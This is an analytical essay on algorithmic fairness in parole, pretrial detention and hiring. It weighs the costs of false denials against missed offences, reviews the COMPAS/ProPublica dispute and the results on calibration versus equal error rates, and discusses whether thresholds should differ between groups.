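The most obvious gap is that *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* leaves out murder, rape and domestic violence. Nearly everyone would accept a lifetime in jail to avoid being murdered, so asking how much jail time they would accept produces no useful answer. But these crimes are a large part of what people fear when a court releases someone. Suppose one in every 100 violent crimes is a murder, a murder is as bad as 50 years in jail, and the other 99 are serious assaults. The average violent crime is then as bad as about seven months in jail. This would greatly lower the threshold,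 to about 14% if every month in jail counts as a harm, but the threshold would still be well above 2.5%.

Medians can also mislead here, because a cost-benefit test adds up everyone's harm. If nine people think a burglary is as bad as a day in jail and one thinks it is as bad as a year, the median is one day but the mean is about 37 days. A minority with a strong fear of crime could therefore shift the ratio considerably without affecting the published medians.

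Bambauer and Roth (2021) independently used the same method to test whether prison sentences are out of proportion to the harm of the crime. They asked people how long they would be willing to spend in prison to avoid being the victim of various crimes, and compared the answers with actual sentences. Their benchmark was the Supreme Court's general limit on punitive damages in civil cases, which is ten times the harm done. The results suggest that courts routinely impose sentences more than ten times as long as the prison time that would match the harm.

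Stevenson and Mayson found similar answers from men and women, but in Bambauer and Roth's survey, women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison. In Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, the four researchers acknowledge that people may not imagine either experience accurately, and that the method leaves out harm to families and neighborhoods.

A parole board could not simply multiply these figures by the length of a denial, because the respondents were imagining going to jail from ordinary life, when the first few days may do much of the damage. *Research roundup* (Nam-Sonenstein, 2024) reports that detention immediately disrupts a person's ability to work, and *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention* (2021) puts the loss from being jailed before trial at almost $30,000 a person. A prisoner at a parole hearing lost his job years ago, so another month may harm him less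 than the first did. But a denial can last for years. Even if each extra month were only a tenth as bad as the survey suggests, five more years would be as bad as six serious assaults.

### Whose losses count

Almost half a million people are in American jails awaiting trial on any given day, far more than the survey results could justify. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that judges, lawmakers and the public give less weight to the suffering of detainees than to that of crime victims. By their figures, detaining someone who poses a 2.5% risk would break even only if a court counted the harm of a month in jail at one-fortieth of what respondents thought it would be for themselves.

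Officials have personal reasons to apply such a discount. A judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime can face bad press and may even lose her job, but if she detains someone who would have done no harm, nobody will know. Parole boards face much the same incentives. The premise that a rule should be judged by harm to everyone is meant to correct this by counting losses that officials don't bear.

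In hiring, most of the losses are in money, so they are easier to put on a common scale, but it is harder to decide whose losses to count. Suppose a bad hire costs a shop $4,000. Turning away a good applicant costs the shop $1,000 in profit and costs the applicant $3,000 in wages before she finds other work. If the shop counts only its own losses, it should reject anyone whose risk of failure is at least 20%. If it also counts the applicant's wages, each error costs $4,000 and the threshold rises to 50%. (The applicants' combined loss is smaller if someone else gets the job.) The argument therefore requires only that employers have a reason for the ratio they use, and in this example counting everyone's losses supports equal weights.

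An employer owes no particular applicant a job, so a rejected applicant usually has no claim to one, however good she would have been. But the rule that rejected her can still do harm, and the harm grows when many employers use the same test. Applying to another employer helps her little if it uses the same vendor. The law already limits an employer's freedom to choose, since disparate impact liability applies even though no plaintiff had a right to the job.

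A private employer has to stay in business and is not a public body, so it seems reasonable to expect it to give applicants' losses some weight, but not always as much as its own. A parole board has much less justification for discounting prisoners' losses, because it acts for the public and a prisoner cannot go to another board.

Some people who share the concern about discrimination raise a different objection. Crime victims often belong to the same groups as the prisoners who are denied parole, and often live in the same neighborhoods, so raising the threshold for denial to protect Black prisoners could lead to more Black crime victims. Stevenson and Mayson mention that people wrongly picture the typical victim as white and wealthy.

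The overlap is a good reason to count both harms, though not to count them equally. It also makes the survey's approach more apt, because a member of such a group really could end up in either position. Stevenson and Mayson found that answers were very consistent across race, gender and social class, so the aversion to jail was not limited to people with little to fear from crime.

### Blackstone's ratio and the case for public safety

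The best-known unequal ratio is Blackstone's ten to one. The Cato Institute's *Blackstone's Ratio* recounts that Benjamin Franklin raised the ten to a hundred, while Otto von Bismarck is believed to have said the reverse, that ten innocent people should suffer before one guilty person escapes. Johnson (2016), in *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice*, writes that the ratio is unimportant and that the maxim expresses a general preference for false acquittals over false convictions. Courts can rely on that general preference because jurors never have to state a number, but the designers of a classifier have to choose one.

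Criminologists adapted the idea to prediction. Blumstein, Farrington and Moitra (1985), in *Delinquency Careers*, studied reoffending among young people in Philadelphia, London and two other places. They used a "civil-libertarian ratio", which is the cost of wrongly labelling someone a future offender divided by the cost of missing one. Despite its name, the ratio does not have to favour civil liberties, since a value below 1 treats missing a future offender as the worse error.

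Moore thinks everyone agrees on which error is worse, at least when a prediction brings extra punishment. He writes that liberal democracies are aware of how often their institutions go wrong and have typically treated false positives as much worse than false negatives. But this agreement is weaker than he suggests. In national surveys of more than 10,000 people, a majority of Americans rated false convictions and false acquittals as equally bad. Some parole agencies that have had to assign weights to the two errors have treated a missed offence as the worse one.

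The case for weighing the two errors unequally is moral as well as political. The victim of a parolee's crime did nothing to bring it about, whereas the prisoner's risk has to be estimated because of his own crime. The state also has a duty to protect people from those it already has in custody. Larry Laudan, a critic of Blackstone to whom Findley (2018) responds, adds the harm that guilty people do after they are set free. That harm may be a side issue at a trial, where the jury is supposed to decide what the defendant has already done, but the risk of it is much of what a parole board has to consider.

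### From the accused to the convicted

Blackstone was writing about people who might be innocent. A prisoner seeking early release has been found guilty, so several reasons for favoring the accused apply less to him or not at all.

One reason the principle became prominent, Epps (2015) explains in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*, is that death was the only penalty for many crimes. A parole board, by contrast, can correct an unwarranted denial at the next hearing, if there is one, although it cannot give back the time. Another reason for the principle is that a wrongful conviction often leaves the real criminal free, a problem discussed in work that *Reliable Justice* (2019) cites, so both errors occur at once. Refusing parole to a harmless prisoner, however, does not leave anyone else at large.

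The most important difference is the presumption of innocence. Stevenson and Mayson use it to argue that courts may not discount a detainee's suffering. They admit, however, that giving that suffering full weight seems unjust in some cases, such as when there is credible evidence that the detainee threatened someone. The presumption no longer applies after conviction, and Moore observes that society takes an offender's interest in liberty less seriously.

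Some writers go further and deny that holding a prisoner who would not have reoffended is an error. Moore quotes Jean Floud and Warren Young, who argued that even if only half of the people detained as dangerous would do serious harm, the other half are not all "in this sense innocent". Others compare dangerous offenders to unexploded bombs, most of which never go off but all of which are dangerous. On this view, an error means putting someone in the wrong risk group, which rarely happens.

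Moore answers that it is hard to say what offence these people are guilty of, since they have already been punished for their past offence and have not committed a new one. The bomb comparison also leaves out the main difficulty, which is that keeping a person locked up, unlike a bomb, can wrong them.

Whether denying parole is like convicting an innocent person depends largely on what the prison sentence means. If a 20-year sentence means that the prisoner deserves 20 years, denying him parole after ten takes away nothing he was owed. If it means that he deserves at least ten years and the rest depends on his risk, then only his risk can justify the second decade, so there is no justification for holding a harmless prisoner past ten years.

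In *Preventive Justice*, Slobogin (2021) proposes making the second meaning law. A judge would set a range of deserved punishments, and the prison would have to release the offender at the bottom of the range unless a risk tool showed a high risk of violent crime. This kind of thinking has some public support. In two Wisconsin polls that Slobogin cites, from 2012 and 2013, most respondents would allow release halfway through a sentence, even for violent offenders, if the prisoner could show that he was no longer a threat.

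Moore shows why letting predictions shorten sentences but never lengthen them would be an unstable compromise. The aim is that nobody suffers from a wrong prediction. But if most prisoners who committed similar crimes get out early, people will come to see the shorter term as normal, and those who stay will reasonably feel that a prediction has added to their punishment.

So Blackstone's reasoning applies only partly to parole. It gives a good reason to treat a prisoner's lost years as a real harm, especially once he has served the minimum he deserves. It does not show that this harm is ten times that of a missed offence, or even that it is greater. For a prisoner who might kill, the missed offence is worse, and the board could reasonably deny parole at a much lower risk of reoffending than it would for a petty thief.

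### Effects beyond the individual case

All of these comparisons add up harms one decision at a time. Epps argues that this is the main mistake in the modern defense of Blackstone, because a general preference for one error changes how the whole system behaves. The preference may help innocent defendants less than it seems to, and could even leave them worse off. For example, if people know that courts acquit many guilty defendants, an acquittal does less to clear an innocent person's name. He also thinks the principle reinforces a failure of the political process in criminal justice, because voters who feel safe from wrongful conviction have little reason to object to harsh punishment.

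The same thing could happen with parole. A board could raise its threshold for denial and release hundreds of people who do well and one who commits a notorious murder. If the legislature responded by abolishing parole, the prisoners the new threshold was meant to help would be worse off. A more lenient threshold might also weaken deterrence, though prisoners would still serve their minimum terms.

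Epps says the size of these effects is uncertain but that they could outweigh the benefits of Blackstone's principle. If they are real, they add to the cost of one error or the other, and a board should include its best estimate of them when it sets the ratio. They do not support going back to equal weights, because equal weights also affect the system.

Some of those effects also count against denying parole. A Louisiana prisoner with a moderate TIGER rating can no longer earn a parole hearing by taking classes or staying out of fights, so he has less reason to do either. Slobogin also cites research suggesting that imprisonment makes some people more likely to reoffend, although the evidence is not conclusive. Where that is true, a board that refuses parole prevents crimes during the extra term but makes others more likely after it ends.

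## Why unwarranted denials fall more often on some protected groups

Even when a cost ratio sets the same threshold for everyone, some groups can suffer far more unwarranted denials than others. Groups can differ in their base rates, in how informative the data are about their members, in how accurately the records label them and in how many cases are available for a developer to learn from. Any one of these differences can produce a gap, and in real data they usually occur together. The best-documented example is COMPAS, the risk tool whose highest-risk group appeared in the detention calculation above.

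### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016, ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and looked up which of them police arrested again within two years. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. COMPAS rates people from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated a score of 5 or more ("medium" or "high") as a prediction of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these figures:

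| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Not rearrested, but rated medium or high | 805 (44.8%) | 349 (23.5%) |
| Rearrested | 1,901 | 966 |
| Rearrested, but rated low | 532 (28.0%) | 461 (47.7%) |
| Share of those rated medium or high who were rearrested | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who were, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

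Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, based its defense on the kind of figure in the last row, which statisticians call precision. A medium or high score meant about the same chance of rearrest for either race, so a judge had no reason to read it differently. Both sides calculated correctly. ProPublica measured how many of the people who were not rearrested had a high score, while Northpointe measured how many of the people with a high score were rearrested.

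The data contained a mistake that both sides missed. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept people it could not follow for two years only if they had already been rearrested. This left 998 too many reoffenders in the data. Removing them lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, and precision to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants. The gap that ProPublica reported stays the same because it is calculated only from people who were not rearrested.

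The two-year limit also affects who counts as a false positive. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) states that ProPublica's false positives are people who went more than two years without a new arrest, so someone arrested in the 25th month counts as a success. Barenstein found 220 people who were rearrested after the two years. Even if all 220 were Black defendants with medium or high scores, removing them would lower the Black false positive rate only to 37%, still well above the white rate.

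### Different base rates under one threshold

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how Northpointe and ProPublica could both be right. For any yes-or-no classifier,

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

For parole, p is the base rate of failure and precision is the share of denied prisoners who would have failed. The false positive rate is the share of would-be successes whom the board denies, and the false negative rate is the share of would-be failures whom it releases.

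Suppose precision is 0.6 and the false negative rate is 0.3. In a group of 1,000 prisoners with a base rate of 50%, 500 would fail on parole, and the board denies 350 of them. Those 350 are 60% of its denials, so it also denies about 233 of the 500 who would have succeeded, or 47%. In a second group of 1,000 with a base rate of 30%, the board denies 210 of the 300 who would fail and 140 of the 700 who would succeed, or 20%. Precision and the false negative rate are the same in both groups, but the rate of unwarranted denials is more than twice as high in the first.

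In the data that ProPublica used, the rearrest rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Putting the white base rate into the formula, while keeping the Black figures for precision and false negatives, lowers the Black false positive rate from 45% to about 27%. By this rough measure, the difference in base rates accounts for about four-fifths of the gap. (It is only rough because a real change in the base rate would probably change the other two figures as well.)

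A single threshold can produce the same pattern without any fault in the score. In this invented example, a calibrated score puts every prisoner at either 20% or 60% risk, and the board denies parole at 50% or more:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners at 60% risk, all denied | 50 | 20 |
| Prisoners at 20% risk, all released | 50 | 80 |
| Base rate of failure | 40% | 28% |
| Unwarranted denials, as a share of would-be successes | 20 of 60 (33%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |
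| Unwarranted grants, as a share of would-be failures | 10 of 40 (25%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |

The parole board treats prisoners with the same risk alike. But prisoners in group A who would succeed on parole are three times as likely to be denied it as those in the other group, because a larger share of them have a 60% risk of failing.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves. They set three conditions:

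- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who will succeed have the same average score in both groups.
- People who will fail have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates.

A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of people who will succeed and y the average score of people who will fail, with both averages the same in each group. In a group with base rate p, the average score is (1 − p)x + py. Calibration requires this average to equal p, so

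(1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

For given values of x and y, only one base rate satisfies this equation, unless x = 0 and y = 1, in which case the score identifies every success and failure with certainty.

When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, but not every score will. Giving everyone the base rate as their score always meets them, but is useless for choosing between people. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. This result applies to human judgments as well as computer scores.

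Neither result rules out equal error rates. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) points out that a score can be calibrated for each group and still give equal error rates at a particular threshold. Suppose 50 of 100 prisoners in one group have an 80% risk of failing on parole and the rest have a 20% risk, while 32 of 100 in another group have a 50% risk and the rest have a risk of about 6%. If a board denies parole at a risk of 40% or more, it wrongly denies a fifth of the prisoners in each group who would succeed and wrongly releases a fifth of those who would fail. Precision still differs, at 80% in the first group and 50% in the second, and real risks would rarely be distributed in a way that makes the error rates equal.

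When base rates differ, developers who do nothing about fairness should expect a gap in error rates between groups. *Group calibration is a byproduct of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) showed that, under reasonable conditions, a trained score gets closer to being calibrated within each group as it approaches the best possible score. Ordinary training therefore tends to produce the calibration that Northpointe defended, along with the unequal errors that ProPublica found. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) calls different base rates a major complication in practice.

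### Less informative data

Even with equal base rates, wrongful denial rates can differ if the data are less informative about one group. Suppose two groups of 100 prisoners each have a base rate of 40%. In the first group, the data separate 50 prisoners with a 10% risk from 50 with a 70% risk. In the second, the data can't distinguish between prisoners, so everyone gets a score of 40%. A board that denies parole at 30% or more wrongly denies a quarter of the would-be successes in the first group and all of them in the second. If it denies parole only at 50% or more, the first group's rate is still a quarter, but the second group's is zero. Poor information pulls scores towards the group's average, which harms would-be successes when that average is at or above the threshold for denial.

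Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, studied what happens when the data are equally informative about two groups but the groups have different averages. In her model, a lender estimates each applicant's ability to repay from financial records and never sees which group the applicant belongs to. For a person with a given true ability,

expected score = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × true ability

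where γ (gamma) is the share of the variation in ability that the data capture. If γ is 0.5 and the group averages are 0 and −1, an applicant with a true ability of 1 has an expected score of 0.5 in the first group and 0 in the second. If the data captured everything, both would score 1. Uncertainty therefore makes good applicants look more like the rest of their group.

Reich plots this case for a strict lender with a cutoff of +1 and a generous one with a cutoff of −1. From her figures, the strict lender refuses 71% of creditworthy applicants in the higher-average group and 91% in the lower-average group. The generous lender refuses 2.5% and 12%, respectively.

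D'Alessandro and colleagues left open whether assigning a higher cost to unwarranted denials would narrow the gap between groups. A lender who did so would lower its cutoff, which in this example prevents most unwarranted denials in both groups and shrinks the gap by more than half. But the relative disparity grows. Creditworthy people in the lower-average group go from being 1.3 times as likely to be refused as those in the other group to nearly five times as likely. Whether unequal costs make the rule fairer therefore depends partly on whether one compares the groups' rates of unwarranted denial by their difference or their ratio.

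Reich proved that a lender can accept creditworthy people at the same rate in both groups only if either the group with lower average creditworthiness receives a larger share of the loans than its share of creditworthy people, or the predictions are more accurate for that group. She recommends collecting more data about that group, which she calls "affirmative information".

Reich tested this on an American household survey, using regular payment of rent, mortgage and utilities as a stand-in for repaying a loan. About 93% of people who had studied beyond high school kept up their payments, compared with 89% of everyone else. A score based on assets, debt and income put reliable payers in the less-educated group at a disadvantage at every cutoff. Reich then gave the model many more facts about that group, and at many cutoffs the lender accepted more of the group's reliable payers. Lowering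 the group's cutoff instead would have led the lender to accept even more of them, but a smaller share of the loans would have been repaid. When Reich let the lender choose new cutoffs to maximize profit, the extra data helped the less-educated group more than a lower cutoff did, except when the lender was least worried about defaults.

This remedy costs money, and it works less well when the cutoff is generous. Some of the extra facts were also sensitive, such as whether a household had enough food. But leaving facts out also has drawbacks. Louisiana's TIGER does not take into account what prisoners have done since entering prison, which makes it harder for a reformed prisoner to stand out from others with a similar past. By Reich's reasoning, this most harms reformed prisoners in groups with high recorded rates of reoffending.

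The same fact can also predict different outcomes for different groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) notes that a woman usually poses less risk of future violence than a man with a similar record, so a score that ignores sex can overstate women's risk. In Broward County, 47.5% of women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. Northpointe offered a version of COMPAS for women, but the county did not use it. Some places, including Wisconsin, have adopted separate tools for men and women.

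Race may affect accuracy in a similar way. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* reports that a simple regression on the COMPAS data was 81% accurate for Black people and 89% accurate for everyone else. Some of that difference could come from base rates, because outcomes are harder to predict in a group whose base rate is closer to 50%.

### Biased labels and records

A score can also be wrong because the records understate how often one group succeeds. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, model a firm that learns from an earlier manager's flawed records. Suppose the manager recognized only 80% of the good workers in a disadvantaged group and recorded the rest as bad. At every test score, the records will then show only 80% of that group's true success rate. A firm that wants at least a 50% chance of success will therefore require a true chance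 of 62.5% from members of this group, but only 50% from everyone else.

The firm loses money by doing this, but it may never find out. When it rejects a good applicant, it never sees how she would have done, so the false record goes uncorrected. Liao and Naghizadeh found the same rise in the threshold when the mistake is in the features, for example when a test consistently underestimates the group's ability. They also considered records that wrongly label unqualified members of the advantaged group as qualified.

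In criminal justice, the equivalent problem is that arrests are used to measure crime, which can make equally law-abiding groups look different. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of minor drug use, for which police arrest Black and white people at different rates. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many people in the COMPAS data with no new arrest may have reoffended.

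Uneven policing could also hide part of the gap in error rates. Reoffenders who are never caught appear in the data as people who did not reoffend. They probably have higher risk scores than people who truly did not reoffend, so including them raises the measured false positive rate. If police are more likely to catch Black reoffenders than white ones, this raises the white rate more, and the true gap is wider than the one ProPublica measured.

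Policing affects the features as well as the label. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) found that Black defendants in the COMPAS data had on average 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants (3.54 against 1.96). On the tool's violence score, Black defendants' false positive rate was 2.9 times as high (14.2% against 4.9%). These results fit the paper's prediction that heavier surveillance raises error rates faster than it raises the number of recorded risk factors. They do not prove that surveillance caused the gap, since the data do not show how many of the extra factors come from policing rather than behavior.

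### Small samples

If one group makes up 2% of the training data, a model that gets half of that group wrong loses only one percentage point of overall accuracy. A model trained to maximize accuracy therefore gains little from learning what is different about the group, and will mostly apply patterns that hold for everyone else. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) raises this concern about risk tools developed mainly on white people, and uses ProPublica's data to test COMPAS on Hispanic defendants.

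A model that estimates risk separately for a small group can be wrong by chance. Suppose 20% of the prisoners in a group would fail on parole, and a board denies parole when the estimated risk is 30% or more. If the developer has records for only 25 of them, there is about an 11% chance that eight or more will have failed, which would put the estimate above the threshold and lead the board to deny parole to everyone in the group. With 2,500 records, this would almost never happen. Chance can also make a group look safer than it is, so small samples do not always lead to more denials.

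Small samples also make unfair treatment harder to detect. After adjusting for criminal record, age and other factors, ProPublica estimated that Black defendants' odds of a medium or high COMPAS score were about 1.6 times those of white defendants, with a fairly narrow margin of error. For Native American defendants, the estimate was about four times the odds, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 18, so the data are consistent with the tool treating them about the same as white defendants or very much worse.

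### What a gap in error rates shows

A gap in error rates can lead to unequal sentences, whatever its cause. Chouldechova considers a court that gives a longer sentence to anyone above a risk score threshold and a shorter one to everyone else. Among people who will not reoffend, the gap between two groups' average sentences equals the difference between the longer and shorter sentences multiplied by the difference between the groups' false positive rates. If a medium or high COMPAS score meant a year in jail and a low score meant none, Black defendants who would not be rearrested would serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants who would not be rearrested.

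It is harder to say whether a gap proves that the tool is unfair. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that it doesn't, because a group's error rate depends on the risk of everyone in it, not only on how the rule treats people near the threshold. In the example of groups A and B, the board could equalize its unwarranted denials only by treating people with the same risk differently, such as by releasing some of group A's prisoners with a 60% risk while holding all of group B's. Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone.

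They do not think calibration proves a tool is fair, either. A bank could score applicants by neighborhood alone, ignoring their income and credit history. If Black and white applicants from the same neighborhood default at similar rates, the score will be calibrated for both races, but the bank can still use it to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas. These unwarranted denials happen because the bank chose not to use income and credit history.

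The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further, arguing that fairness doesn't require an algorithm to pass any of the usual statistical tests, except perhaps calibration. He imagines people who each carry a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and an algorithm that predicts heads whenever that chance is above 50%. Nobody could make better predictions or has a complaint about bias. He then divides the people between two rooms. In the first, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and eight have coins with a 12.5% chance. In the second, ten have a 60% chance and ten have a 40% chance. On average, half the coins in each room land heads, but the algorithm wrongly predicts heads for 30% of the coins that land tails in the first room and 40% in the second. The error rates differ even though the base rates are equal and the algorithm is perfectly fair.

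The example works because the coins' chances are known exactly and a person's room has nothing to do with their coin. Neither is true of parole. A prisoner's risk is estimated from facts that somebody chose to record, and past discrimination may have affected those facts. According to a reply to Hedden, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, his reasoning does not apply to most current automated decision systems, and the tests he rejects may even be necessary for some of them. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* challenges the special status of calibration. It argues that people do not consider a lack of calibration to be unfair bias in ordinary hiring, so it is hard to see why it should count as unfair bias when an algorithm is involved.

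Deborah Hellman, a law professor, defends error-rate comparisons in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). Equal precision ensures that a score means the same thing for each group, which bears on what a judge should believe about a defendant, but fairness usually concerns what the judge should do. Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In the COMPAS data, this ratio was about three to two for Black defendants and about three to four for white defendants. She considers such a difference a good reason to suspect unfairness, though not unfair in itself.

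Despite the objections, a gap between two groups' error ratios does show that mistakes, whether innocent or unjust, fall more heavily on one group, and it gives an auditor a reason to find out which kind they are. The gap does not show that a court gives different weight to the two groups' freedom, because the same cost ratio can produce very different error ratios in different pools of people. Groups A and B, for instance, have error ratios of 2:1 and 1:2 under one threshold.

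Chouldechova found that among people scored by COMPAS who were not rearrested, Black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of a medium or high score that white defendants had. Adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge reduced this to 1.7 times, so those factors explain only part of the gap. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* used methods designed to isolate the effect of race, such as matching Black defendants with similar defendants of other races. It estimates that COMPAS scores are 12 to 19% higher for Black people, and 5 to 9% higher for Hispanic people, than for otherwise similar people.

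The article concludes that race itself causes higher scores, which is a strong conclusion to draw from these data. The COMPAS questionnaire has more than 130 questions, and the public data cover only some of its topics, so defendants who look alike in the data may have given different answers. Even if those answers explained the whole difference in scores, they might reflect poverty or heavy policing, and a court would still have to decide whether it was fair to use them.

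### How often and how badly

An error rate measures how often unwarranted denials occur, but not how much harm each one does. A higher error rate for one group is therefore not enough to show that each denial harms its members more.

For jobs, some of that evidence comes from research on savings. *Wealth, Race, and Consumption Smoothing of Typical Income Shocks* (Ganong, Jones, Noel et al., 2020) used bank records to track household spending when pay changed. After a similar loss of income, Black households cut their spending 50% more than white households, and Hispanic households 20% more. Differences in savings and other easily available wealth explained nearly all of this. The study measured changes in pay rather than rejected job applications, but someone who misses out on a job also has to live on less. The findings suggest that the extra harm comes from having little money to fall back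 on, so a white applicant without savings would suffer it too. The harm also grows if the next employer uses the same test.

The evidence that prison is worse for some groups than others is clearer for sex and disability than for race. In the Bureau of Justice Statistics survey *Sexual Victimization in Prisons and Jails Reported by Inmates, 2011–12*, 6.9% of women in prison said that another inmate had sexually victimized them in the past year, compared with 1.7% of men. So did 6.3% of prisoners with serious psychological distress, compared with 0.7% of those with no sign of mental illness. An extra year in prison therefore carries a greater risk of sexual victimization for women and for prisoners in serious distress. Bambauer and Roth found that women would endure more than men to avoid prison, which also suggests that prison is worse for women. Stevenson and Mayson, however, found little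 difference by race or sex in how people compared time in jail with being the victim of a crime, which counts against assuming that a month in jail is worse for the average Black defendant than for the average white one.

The group with the higher error rate may not be the one that suffers more harm overall. Suppose a parole board wrongly denies 30 of every 100 people who would have succeeded on parole in one group, and 20 of every 100 in another. If each denial does twice as much harm in the second group, its 20 denials do as much harm as 40 would in the first. Auditors who compared only error rates would wrongly conclude that the first group was worse off.

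## Whether the weights should differ between groups

A parole board or employer that finds more unwarranted denials in one group than in another has three policies to choose from:

| Policy | What is the same for every group | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| One cost ratio | The cost ratio, and so the threshold | Error rates |
| Harm-based ratios | The method of measuring harm | Cost ratios, thresholds and error rates |
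| Equal error rates, exactly or nearly | The share of would-be successes who are denied | Thresholds, and the cost ratios they imply |

### One ratio gives one threshold

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues compared the first and third policies for courts that detain people before trial. In their model, a court gains one unit for each violent crime that detention prevents and loses c units for each person it detains, with c between 0 and 1. The court should therefore detain everyone whose risk is c or more, whatever their group.

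They then proved that a court that wants equal rates of unwarranted detention should still use thresholds, but usually a different one for each group. Suppose a court detains a man with a 10% risk and releases two others from his group who each have a 55% risk. Detaining him adds 0.9 unwarranted detentions on average. Detaining the other two instead would also add 0.9, but it would prevent 1.1 crimes rather than 0.1. A court that keeps making such swaps ends up with a risk threshold within each group. These thresholds would be the same only if the groups' risks happened to be distributed so that a single threshold gave equal rates. The proof also covers courts that allow a small gap in error rates. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) notes that group thresholds are optimal for a broad family of fairness constraints.

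To measure the effect of equalizing false positive rates, Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained their own risk model on 3,377 defendants from Broward County and used it to select the riskiest 30% for detention. With one threshold, 32% of the Black defendants who were not arrested for a violent crime in the next two years would be detained, compared with 14% of the white ones. Equalizing those rates raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%, and 14% of the people detained were defendants whom the single threshold would have released. Part of this follows from fixing the number of detainees, since each riskier Black defendant who was released had to be replaced by a less risky white one.

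But using one threshold does not guarantee fair treatment. The bank that scored applicants by neighborhood alone harmed a group by ignoring facts about its members, and an official can also favor a group by ignoring such facts. In an example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 20% of defendants of each race reoffend. The official uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but assigns every white defendant a risk of 20%. If the official then applies a 30% threshold to everyone, only Black defendants are detained. The argument for a single ratio therefore assumes that the developer has tried equally hard to tell people apart in every group.

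A court can also reduce the harm without using separate thresholds. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest collecting more data, raising the threshold for everyone, or replacing jail with community supervision, so that each mistake does less damage.

### What two thresholds imply about costs

If a board denies parole at a risk of t or more, it treats an unwarranted denial as t / (1 − t) times as bad as an unwarranted grant. A threshold of 0.5 in one group and 0.6 in another implies ratios of 1.0 and 1.5. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention thresholds of 0.2 for Black defendants and 0.1 for white defendants, which imply ratios of 0.25 and 0.11. A court using these thresholds gives an unwarranted detention 2.25 times as much weight, relative to an unwarranted release, when the defendant is Black.

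These figures are only ratios, so a ratio of 1.5 could mean that the board thinks an unwarranted denial does 50% more harm in the second group, or that it thinks a crime by someone in that group does a third less harm. The second view is hard to defend, particularly because the victims often belong to the same group. A board with two thresholds should therefore say which error's weight it has changed. If it doubled both weights for one group to show that it valued the group's welfare more, the threshold would not change.

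Two thresholds can also be consistent with a single cost ratio if the scores are wrong for one group. In the earlier example, a firm's former manager recognized only 80% of the good workers in a disadvantaged group. An applicant from that group with a true 50% chance of success therefore has a recorded chance of 40%, or a 60% risk of failure. If the firm rejects members of this group at a recorded risk of 60% and other applicants at 50%, it applies the same threshold to everyone's true risk. This is the strongest argument for separate thresholds, but the firm would need to know how large the manager's error was.

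### How a fairness constraint becomes a set of costs

The constraint in the third policy changes the costs of errors, even though the board only has to say how far apart the error rates may be and doesn't have to set cost ratios.

Menon and Williamson (2017) showed in *The cost of fairness in classification* that common fairness measures can be written in terms of errors and their costs. Suppose that, among applicants who would do well, an employer hires 80% of the men and 60% of the women. If we guessed these applicants' sex from the decision alone, calling everyone hired a man and everyone rejected a woman, we would be wrong for 20% of the men and 60% of the women, an average of 40%. The gap in hiring rates always equals 1 minus twice this average, here 20 percentage points. If the decision revealed nothing about sex, the average would be 50% and the gap would be zero.

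A designer can therefore minimize the cost of bad hiring decisions minus some multiple, λ (lambda), of the cost of wrong guesses about sex. If the aim is to bring the overall hiring rates of men and women closer together, the two hiring errors cost the same and there are as many men as women, the employer should hire when

chance of success > 0.5 + λ(m − 0.5)

where m is the probability, judging by the applicant's record, that the applicant is a man. With λ at 0.2 and sex known, men need a 60% chance of success and women 40%. If the classifier cannot see sex, the threshold slides with the record. Anyone whose record looks 90% likely to be a man's needs a 58% chance, including a woman with that record.

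*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) turned the idea into a general procedure. It converts a fairness constraint into a series of ordinary cost-sensitive classification problems, which any algorithm that accepts a separate cost for each training example can solve. The procedure works like a game in which one player picks the classifier with the lowest total cost and the other raises the cost of whatever breaks the constraint.

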